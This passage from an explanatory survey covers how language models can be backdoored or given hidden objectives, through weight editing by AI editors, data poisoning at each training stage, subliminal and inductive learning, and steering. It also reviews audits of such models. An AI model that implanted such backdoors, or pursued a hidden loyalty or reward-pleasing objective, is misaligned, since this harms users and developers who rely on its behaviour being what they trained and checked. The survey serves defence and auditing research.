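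The models scored well at reading small networks and writing new ones. When asked to repair a language model, none came close to matching a fix calculated with gradients, and most attempts failed or damaged other abilities. The three Claude models did no better than guessing at recognising impossible edits, which need knowledge the target never had. Von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between editing models and between tasks in *IWIBench*, a separate benchmark of ten text tasks, run mostly on a Gemma model with four billion weights. New aliases and recodings were the easiest to install.

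### A backdoor from a written description

In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University found that a cheap model could reliably implant a backdoor in a language model, even though this requires a precise change, as the hard repairs do. They used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is from the same family as the weakest model in the WeightBench table, on a low reasoning setting. They gave it a plain-language description of the backdoor and a few hundred labelled reviews, but no training tools, editing formula or advice about which part of the network to edit.

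The backdoor was harmless. The edited model was supposed to label a positive review as negative when a trigger appeared at a set place in the prompt, and to classify reviews normally otherwise, even if the prompt contained something very similar to the trigger. Liu and colleagues used three target models, with 0.8 to 3 billion weights, and two sets of reviews, one of films and one of businesses. They ran three sessions for each combination of model and review set, and all 18 sessions produced a working backdoor.

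The mean attack success rate was 99.2% on the kind of review used for the edit and 97.6% on the other kind. Before the edits, the models mislabelled at most 5.1% of positive reviews when the trigger was present. Average accuracy on ordinary reviews barely changed, and average scores on tests of general ability stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. A session took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74 in fees for the editor.

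Standard benchmarks of general ability did not expose the edits. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using signed build records and file fingerprints to verify where a checkpoint came from, instead of relying on its test scores. They also recommend testing with varied text. Models edited using business reviews wrongly responded to near-copies of the trigger more often when tested on film reviews, with error rates 8.75 to 10.5 points higher.

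The gap between these results and WeightBench's probably has more to do with the tasks than with the editors. In the Tsinghua study, the editor could repeatedly try its changes on the target and compare the results with an exact standard. It needed this feedback because its first attempts also set off the backdoor on many inputs that only resembled the trigger, and it revised them several times before submitting. Searching with such good feedback doesn't require the kind of understanding that the critics found lacking.

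Liu and colleagues tested only one editor and did not run a human-designed method such as BadEdit under the same conditions, so their results don't show that the language model edits better than an expert would. They used two datasets of English reviews and a fixed prompt template, and they tested each edited checkpoint without training it further.

### From a trigger to a goal

Designing an editing method used to take more work than running it. BadEdit ran in minutes, but its designers first had to work out the method. The Tsinghua editor did the design work too. For a small open model and a precisely stated rule, an attacker now only needs the skill to describe the rule, collect some examples and set a pass mark. The attacker still has to be able to read and overwrite the weights. Editing a frontier model would also cost more, because every trial means running the target, and the $1.74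 doesn't include the graphics card.

Success is easy to define when the right answer is one of two words, but much harder to define for goal-editing, because a goal affects choices across situations that may have little in common. An editor working from a short list of test situations could produce a model that behaves as intended only in those situations. BadEdit's sentiment backdoor had a problem of this kind, since it weakened when the label was a synonym. The Qwen repair had a broader aim than the Tsinghua backdoor and took Astra most of a day, even with clear feedback from a maths score.

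Goal-editing may also require a better understanding of trained weights than these models have shown. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is closer to a goal than looping is. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra which of two small language models was sycophantic, an easier task than making a model sycophantic. Maier reports that Astra failed in all four attempts from the weights alone. It got three pairs out of three right once it could see the models' attention patterns, though guessing would produce that result one time in eight.

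The best evidence on the other side comes from *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that install new abilities in small networks. One network could walk to a named object in a simulated room but never picked anything up. After an edit based on eight demonstrations, it picked up the requested object 98.4% of the time and did just as well with colours and object types that weren't in the demonstrations. Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations reached at most 1.1% when it preserved the network's old ability. The edit worked by connecting the new action to navigation the network had already learned.

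This goes beyond a fixed response, because the network has to reach a different object each time. If a frontier model already represents what would benefit a particular person, an edit might likewise only have to connect that knowledge to the model's choices. But the network picks up an object because its instructions specify it. A secretly loyal model would have to recognise opportunities that nobody had pointed out and act on them while appearing to do something else. None of these experiments tried to produce that behaviour by editing.

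## How data poisoning works

In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples to the training data, and the developer's own training run produces the weight changes the attacker wants. A few hundred poisoned examples can be enough, even when the rest of the data contains hundreds of billions of tokens.

### From a poisoned example to a behaviour

A poisoned document can contain a trigger followed immediately by the response the attacker wants. The training program shuffles the data, so this document usually ends up in a batch made up mostly of ordinary ones. The model has not yet learned to link the trigger to the attacker's response, so it gives that response a low probability. The loss on those tokens is therefore high, and the training step adjusts the weights to make the response more likely in that context.

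A model with just two weights shows why the ordinary documents don't undo this. Let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and let the probability of the attacker's response be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + bt

The weight a sets how likely the response is in general, and b is the link from the trigger to the response. Let y be 1 for a poisoned example, which contains the response, and 0 for a clean one, which doesn't. The loss is −log p in the first case and −log(1 − p) in the second, and the gradients are

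∂L/∂a = p − y

∂L/∂b = (p − y)t

Clean examples never contain the trigger, so t = 0, their gradient for b is exactly zero, and no amount of clean data weakens the link between the trigger and the response. Poisoned examples also raise a, the baseline tendency to give the response, but the far more numerous clean examples lower it again, which keeps the response rare when the trigger is absent.

Suppose the clean data holds a at −5. Each poisoned example then raises b by s(1 − p), where s is the learning rate divided by the number of examples in a batch. If s is 0.1, the link grows like this:

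| Poisoned examples seen | Probability of the attacker's response after the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1.8% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 200 | 93% |

These figures are the same whether the dataset also holds ten thousand clean examples or ten billion, because in this model the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the dataset.

A real network has no weight reserved for the trigger, so it has to learn to detect it. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed the smallest model that can do this, a single neuron with linear and squared terms. They examined how the required trigger strength, α, depends on the share, π, of one class of training examples that carries the trigger. In a purely linear model, α grows in proportion to π^(−1/2), so cutting the share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong. When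 the neuron can learn a feature of its own, the poisoned examples turn that feature towards the trigger, and α grows only in proportion to π^(−1/4). The same cut then requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. To a first approximation, accuracy on clean inputs doesn't change in either case.

Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism consistent with experiments in which the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depended on the size of the corpus. It explains only part of that result, because their formula still depends on the poisoned share of the data. They also assume that training finds the best possible fit to a fixed mixture of data. Language model pretraining uses most documents only about once, which is closer to the counting in the table.

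The poisoned share of the training data matters more when the poison contradicts the clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the tokens in a pretraining corpus and measured perplexity on clean text, which is higher the worse a model predicts the text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law, Cε^k, where C and k depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Corrupted text of this kind and clean text train the model toward conflicting predictions on the same inputs, whereas a backdoor concerns inputs that the clean text never includes.

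### How many documents it takes

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data and ran each configuration three times.

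The planted behaviour was a denial of service, in which the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. A rise above 50 means noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

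In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which gives these shares:

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
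| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poison was about as effective in the last row as in the first, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could have offset the dilution. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and the attack still worked about equally well.

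In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They took a half-pretrained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued training it with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the model needed more in total when each batch contained many of them. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison, but leave this for others to test.

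The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The study did not test whether these backdoors survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a product. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on that question, including the Sleeper Agents experiments, as inconclusive. They also left open whether more complex behaviours take more data. Gibberish suited the experiment because they could measure it straight after pretraining, but it is a very simple behaviour to learn. Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size, but this extrapolates beyond the largest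 model tested, which had 13 billion weights.

More harmful behaviour seems to require more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of three models and then trained them, on clean data, into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, so the largest was less than a third the size of the largest in the 2025 study. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned.

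Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. The success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, with the more effective of two triggers and the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. With the other trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents for that trigger to 2,500, the rate in a single run was 1.4%, against 0% without the trigger. The gibberish experiment had a far stronger effect with a tenth as many documents, although the comparison isn't exact because Hu and colleagues measured success after several further rounds of training.

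The rise with model size is a bad sign for larger models. But every model received the same number and share of poisoned documents, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters for this behaviour.

### Poison at each stage of training

Text from the web reaches a model only if a crawler collects it and the developer keeps it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of this for comments posted under web pages. They multiplied the chances that a page accepts comments, that the extracted text includes them, and that the page survives routine cleaning. The result was 0.13%, which would cover more documents than Wikipedia contributes to one open corpus.

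Graf and colleagues wrote text that favoured one company over a rival and added it to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the models preferred the favoured company 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of this effect in the two largest models, leaving differences of 0.9 and 2.6 points.

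Banerjee and Aarne report a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails with the planted text.

Attackers can poison instruction data with examples of the exact exchange they want the model to learn. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Corrupting 90 of the refusals (2%) was enough to make the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Without the trigger, the models almost never complied with harmful requests.

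Preference data consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one, and an attacker can swap the labels on prompts that contain a trigger. How well this works depends on how the developer uses the pairs. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model trains directly on the pairs, and Sanderson and colleagues reached 100% success on their smallest model by swapping 2% of them. The older method first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the main model's scores. With that method, swapping 5% of the pairs had no meaningful effect on its own.

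In the older method, the reward model has to learn to favour harmful answers after the trigger, and the main model has to produce some of those answers before they can be rewarded. This would explain why the attack succeeded once Sanderson and colleagues had poisoned the instruction data as well. The poisoned instructions gave the main model a tendency to give harmful answers, which the reward model could then reinforce. Training on clean preference data brought the instruction backdoor's success rate close to zero. Testing either poisoned dataset alone would therefore have made both look harmless.

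In reinforcement learning with automatic checks, the dataset contains tasks such as maths problems but no full answers for the model to copy, so the poison can only influence which of the model's own answers earn a reward. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of about 8,000 to 13,000 problems in maths, science and programming. After training on the maths set, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights gave harmful replies to 64.3% of triggered prompts, up from 10.1%. Training on the 200 poisoned tasks alone produced a rate of 60.5%, so the thousands of clean tasks did not dilute the backdoor. Guo and colleagues report that 200 tasks are enough whatever the size of the set, but their three sets differ in size by less than a factor of two, while the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues covered a hundredfold range.

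### Behaviour that the poison doesn't contain

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a trait passes from one model to another through data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything but numbers. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists and then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before. The student has to start from the same base model as the teacher.

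A likely explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. Training the student to pick the same numbers also changes its other behaviour, because the same weights produce both. If the two models began with identical weights, these side effects tend to push the student towards the teacher's trait. Nief and colleagues cite evidence for this from Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the effect disappears when training skips the tokens on which teacher and student would have predicted differently.

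The effect is fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the teacher model had a preference for wolves. Wolves appeared in 8.9% of the student model's answers before training and in 50.4% after training with a rank-32 adapter. With a rank-2 adapter, the figure after training was 1.0%. Removing the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training lowered the rank-32 figure to 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

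In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) did pass on a trait while training all the weights of a Gemma model, although in most runs it faded as training continued. "Artifact" may therefore be too strong a word, but an attacker couldn't rely on this method without knowing a good deal about how the developer trains its models.

An inductive backdoor arises when a model generalises from narrow examples to behaviour that the examples don't show. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2025 experiment that Clarke and colleagues describe. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model then took on the persona of somebody from the 19th century when asked about other things. None of the examples was harmful, and none included an instruction to change persona.

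An inductive backdoor may affect the model's internals differently from an ordinary one. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that several ordinary backdoors share internal features that seem to switch the model into the attacker's mode. In a model with an inductive backdoor, only two features consistently controlled the biased behaviour. Both were specific to one country and its language, so the model had learned an association with a topic instead of a general switch.

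Triggers can also generalise. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes coding models that write vulnerable code when they infer that they are working alongside other AI agents. A model trained on a wide range of signs of other agents responded to new kinds of sign 97.6% of the time by one measure and 66% by another. A model trained on a narrow range responded 18.5% of the time by the first measure. The wider training set was also larger, so its variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

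Poisoned reasoning in one subject can change a model's behavior in another. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered only the reasoning in a set of worked solutions and left the questions and final answers unchanged. Training on altered solutions in a subject such as organic chemistry changed what the models recommended in another, such as online privacy, which the training set didn't cover. The attack success rate was above 70%. Some poisoned datasets have passed some of the data filters researchers tried on them.

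### Predicting what training will produce

Someone who poisons data has to predict how the examples will affect the model in training, whereas someone who edits weights can test the new checkpoint immediately and change it again. The same poisoned examples can have very different effects in different datasets.

Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular name. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. Mixing in 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, created a backdoor. The student then answered in German 72.0% of the time when the name appeared in the prompt, and never when it didn't.

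In the poisoned lists, the name always appears together with the number task, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which requires a smaller change to the model. An ordinary question contains the name but no number task, so the student answers it in English. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the fraction of the trait that the student picks up is

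L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(h + qN))

P and N are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants h and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues set h to 50 and c to 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, but adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

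The formula also implies a minimum amount of poisoned data, because the term c/P remains no matter how much clean data there is. In the experiments, the student needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. But the formula doesn't explain why a Gemma model picked up the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

The effect isn't limited to number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grader. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, close to the 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean and had an ordinary instruction, the figure rose to 15.7%. An auditor who trained a model on only the suspicious examples to test them would have seen almost no increase in misaligned answers.

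Even researchers who control the whole experiment can wrongly predict what will trigger a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor that its designers expected to respond to any phrase with the same structure as the trigger, because that seemed the simplest pattern for a small adapter to learn. They tested 42 phrases and found that the model had learned a narrower pattern.

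An attacker can test the attack on another model first, but is unlikely to match the developer's data, settings and later stages of training exactly. The language model that planted backdoors at Tsinghua needed several attempts, and it could test each one within minutes. An outsider who poisons a pretraining corpus may have to wait months for the developer to release the model before learning whether the attack worked.

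## Implanting an objective rather than a fixed response

Weight editing and data poisoning can both implant a fixed response with little effort. BadEdit edited one into a model in minutes, and 250 poisoned documents made models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger. A hidden objective is harder to implant because the attacker specifies only the goal, and the model has to generate the actions that serve it.

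### A test for an objective

A reasonable test for an implanted objective is whether the model pursues the same end by different means in new situations. Suppose an attacker trains a model to favour a certain company. If the model only adds the company's products to every shopping list, it has learned a fixed response. But if it also plays down the company's faults when summarising a court case and steers a programmer towards the company's software, although no training example covered law or programming, an objective of serving the company explains its behaviour better than a list of habits does.

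*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a paper sceptical of attributing goals to models, discusses a more formal definition based on a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. A decision is goal-directed with respect to that function to the extent that the hypothesis that it maximises the score predicts it well. On this definition, goal-directedness is a matter of degree, and a simple rule may predict the same decisions equally well. A good test therefore includes cases where the rule and the supposed goal lead to different choices.

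Most of the implants in earlier sections fail this test. BadEdit's sentiment backdoor weakened when the label was replaced with a synonym. Lamerton and Roger's models also fail, because they always serve their politician in the same way, by encouraging the user. Some black-box audits, in which the auditor can only converse with the model, missed these loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, cites proof-of-concept models as evidence that training can already give open models a secret loyalty. That is true of narrow loyalties, but these models don't show that training can produce a model that finds its own ways to act on a loyalty.

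### A model trained to please its graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues produced a model that does much better on the test. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

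In the first stage, which was meant to imitate extra pretraining, both groups trained their model only on synthetic documents, not conversations. The documents described 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote or state a country's population in brackets.

The second stage rewarded the model for acting on what it had read. Marks and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Sheshadri and colleagues used direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers in which one exploited many of the biases and the other few. They kept five biases out of this stage by removing every example in which any of them applied or appeared.

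Sheshadri and colleagues then wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five from the second stage and the five they had held out. Preference training made the model exploit both groups more often. No example had rewarded the held-out five, so the model can't have learned each of them separately. An aim of pleasing reward models would explain the increase. When they replaced preference training with supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers, the behaviour didn't generalise in this way.

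This is good evidence for an objective, but it is limited in an important way because the documents had described the held-out biases. The model already had a list of ways to pursue the objective and didn't need to invent any. It may instead have learned to do anything the documents mentioned, whether or not reward models were supposed to like it. Documents that also described unrewarded habits would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

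Some internal evidence suggests a common cause. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features, and found one feature that was active both when the model exploited several quite different biases and when it processed the documents about them. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so it isn't a dedicated "reward model" feature.

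Marks and colleagues then asked four human teams to find out what was wrong with their model, without telling them its aim. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that attempted the same task with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Within a single run, the investigator tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%.

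An auditor can also find a model's habits without finding the objective behind them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter that makes fine-tuned models describe what their fine-tuning taught them. They added it to the replicated model and asked 100 general questions. The model described 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without the adapter, and one of the 16 was a bias it had not been trained to exhibit. None of its answers mentioned the aim of pleasing reward models. A defender who finds several apparently unrelated oddities therefore has reason to look for something they have in common.

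Other behaviours are just as easy to train in, though it's less clear that they are objectives. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained half of the models on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour, and the other half on 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

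Flattery is a habit, but loyalty to a country could meet the test for an objective. The measurements don't show whether it does, because the evaluators generated scenarios to bring out each behaviour and scored only whether it appeared. These experiments used far more data than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, but they weren't designed to find the minimum needed, so the difference is weak evidence of how much more data an objective needs.

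AuditBench also compares kinds of access, on a larger scale than the game with four human teams. With ordinary chat, an AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time. The most successful tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped on some models, but less overall. Access to the weights was therefore less useful here than in the human game, where the teams with the weights also had the training data.

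### Broad behaviour from narrow examples

Training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes, and the models began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the control experiment, in which nearly identical code appeared as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the models must have learned something from the apparent intent behind the code.

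The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches the model to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, and fine-tuning makes one of them more prominent. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that a few examples of bad code can't plausibly teach a model to give malicious medical and political advice, so it must have had that ability already. In the persona-subspace study, removing a small set of directions from the model's internal activity during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a compatible explanation, that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep its characters apart.

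Emergent misalignment meets only half of the test for an implanted objective. The models behave badly in new situations and in different ways, but their answers needn't serve a common end, and no particular person benefits. The finding is still relevant to implanting loyalties because it suggests that poisoned data might only have to make a large model act on information it already has about a person's interests. How much data that would take is unknown, and playing a disloyal character is easier than pursuing one person's interests consistently through a long task.

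The form of the fine-tuning data also affects whether a model becomes misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the relevant features to stories about villains and domination in a pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did.

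### Changing a goal while the network runs

Weight editing has produced nothing comparable to the model that behaves in ways reward models score highly. The closest experiments change a network's activations (the numbers it calculates for a particular input) rather than its weights.

An early example is the maze-solving network studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The network had 3.5 million weights and had learned to find a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, as though it had two goals. Three distances in the maze predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

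About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 grids of activations that tracked the position of the cheese. They set one of that layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5. The network then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Because the network found its own way there, the same edit produced different routes to the new target.

The edits gave only partial control. Mini and colleagues measured how readily the network took the steps towards each target square, on a scale from 0 to 1. In mazes 13 squares wide, editing one grid gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also have been tracking it.

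This edit also may not have changed the network's goal. Changing an activation that marks the position of the cheese is like showing the network cheese where there is none, so the network may have been pursuing the same goal in the wrong place. Mini and colleagues also subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze, and the network often behaved as if there were no cheese. Similarly, making a model mistake a user for its principal is different from making it loyal to that principal.

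Persona vectors apply this idea to language models. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?*, a researcher prompts a model to show a trait, then to suppress it, and compares the activations. If h₊ and h₋ are the average activations in the two cases, the vector and the intervention are

v = h₊ − h₋

h′ = h + αv

where h is an activation vector during a new conversation and α sets the strength of the change. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The vectors also predict how narrow fine-tuning will shift a model's personality.

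Vetter and colleagues raised the rate of misaligned answers in well-behaved models to as much as 62% by strengthening single features, and used the same method to bring misaligned models back almost to normal. Adding the persona directions from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* to an untouched model produced misaligned answers at a rate of up to 45.4%. All of these interventions happened at run time, so they end when the person running the model stops applying them. They also change general traits such as malice, which affect how a model acts in many situations but don't give it a particular objective.

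### Storing the change in the weights

An editor can make some of these changes permanent. In a feed-forward layer, each entry of the key k scales one column of W. If the editor adds αv to column i, the layer's output changes from Wk to

W′k = Wk + αkᵢv

The layer now pushes the model towards the trait whenever entry kᵢ is active. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes this kind of edit as a steering vector with a condition attached. The condition is whatever pattern that entry already detects, which may not be a pattern the editor wants.

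Editing a model's weights and steering its activations at run time can each produce some changes that the other can't. A layer adds its result to a copy of its input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that steering after the layer acts on the sum, whereas changing the layer's weights affects only the part that the layer adds.

Weight arithmetic avoids the conversion by starting from the weight difference between a base model and a fine-tuned copy. As *Plato's Form* (2026) explains, adding or subtracting this difference can transfer a behaviour to another model, combine it with others or partly remove it. In 2025 Fierro and Roger used a variant to control traits such as sycophancy. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to show the trait and another to show its opposite, then added a multiple of the difference:

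θ′ = θ + α(θ₊ − θ₋)

The change is stored in the weights and can affect every weight that fine-tuning touched. α determines how much of the trait the model acquires. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies the same kind of scaling to a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Raising the multiplier from 0 to 1 shifts the arm from its original style of carrying objects to the one learned in fine-tuning.

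In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) measured how editing weights changed the priorities of networks with only 322 weights. The networks choose between keeping a promise to a small group and helping a larger one. Ji trained two copies from the same starting point, the first to favour keeping the promise and the second to favour helping the larger group. Moving the first copy's weights halfway to the second's made it choose the larger group in 60% of conflicts. Moving them three-quarters of the way raised this to 97.5%, while random changes of the same size gave 2.0%.

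A weight difference can carry a hidden objective. The replicated model that pleases reward models consists of Llama and a series of adapters, which Sheshadri and colleagues trained one after another and then added together. A person could give the original Llama the same objective by adding the combined adapter to it, without knowing how the weights encode that objective. But Sheshadri and colleagues first had to train the adapters on examples.

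### Goal-editing in 2026

Calculating the weight changes that would give a model a new aim, without first training a model to have it, is much harder. No experiment published up to December 2026 appears to have done this for an open-ended aim in a general-purpose language model.

Ji's main experiments come closest, but they use small models built for the purpose. One model reads descriptions of two workshops and gives each a score of n + w, where n is the number of people it would help and w depends on the organiser's commitment to run it. After training, w was about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge, and it was 0 when there was no commitment. Ji changed the first two values to 2.5 and 4.5, which had predictable effects:

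| Commitment to a workshop for three people | Its score after the edit | Alternatives for which the model kept the commitment | Alternatives for which it broke the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary promise | 5.5 | Five people | Six people |
| Formal pledge | 7.5 | Six people | Eight people |

When the new values favoured the larger group, the model chose that group every time over a promise and 83.3% of the time over a pledge. The errors came from misreading a number in the text. The edit didn't make the model more likely to break commitments when the difference between the groups was small. The edit did change the model's priorities, but the model's design gave each priority a single weight that Ji could identify. Ji leaves open whether an editor could find anything equivalent in an ordinary language model.

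Ji also shows that an edit can look like a change in priorities when it only makes the network answer a different question. A second kind of network had a separate column of weights for each question it could answer. Ji overwrote the column for "which option should the group choose?" with the one for "which option helps more people?". The network went from never choosing the larger group in a conflict to always choosing it, and its factual answers remained perfect. But under a stricter policy, in which a promise should still win when the other group is only slightly larger, the edited network failed every such case. A test containing only conflicts that the larger group should win would have missed this.

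Editing has been less successful at changing the judgement of full-sized language models. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reports an attempt to edit a model so that it would evaluate things as a particular expert would. The edits produced small, useful shifts, but often worked poorly when the expert's judgements were far from the model's own. This is discouraging for an attacker, since a hidden objective would usually be far from anything the developer had trained the model to do.

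Most work on weight-space programming edits a model's knowledge and skills rather than its objectives. Von Csefalvay and colleagues set tasks such as changing what a word means, updating a piece of information and stopping a model from using a word. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) shows that an open model with 27 billion weights can make itself more accurate and repair a damaged copy of itself.

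Edits to skills can still have wide effects. One mathematics edit that Hu and colleagues obtained from GPT-6 Astra changed only 1,023 weights, but it also raised the small Qwen model's score for following instructions by 12.18 percentage points and its score on science problems by 20.10. Another edit to the same matrix changed about a million weights and raised the mathematics score by only 5 points, so the number of weights changed is a poor predictor of an edit's effect. The wide benefits may mean only that the edit fixed a fault that was lowering the model's performance on every task. They don't show that an editor could make a model pursue a new objective across all those tasks.

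### Why goals are hard to edit

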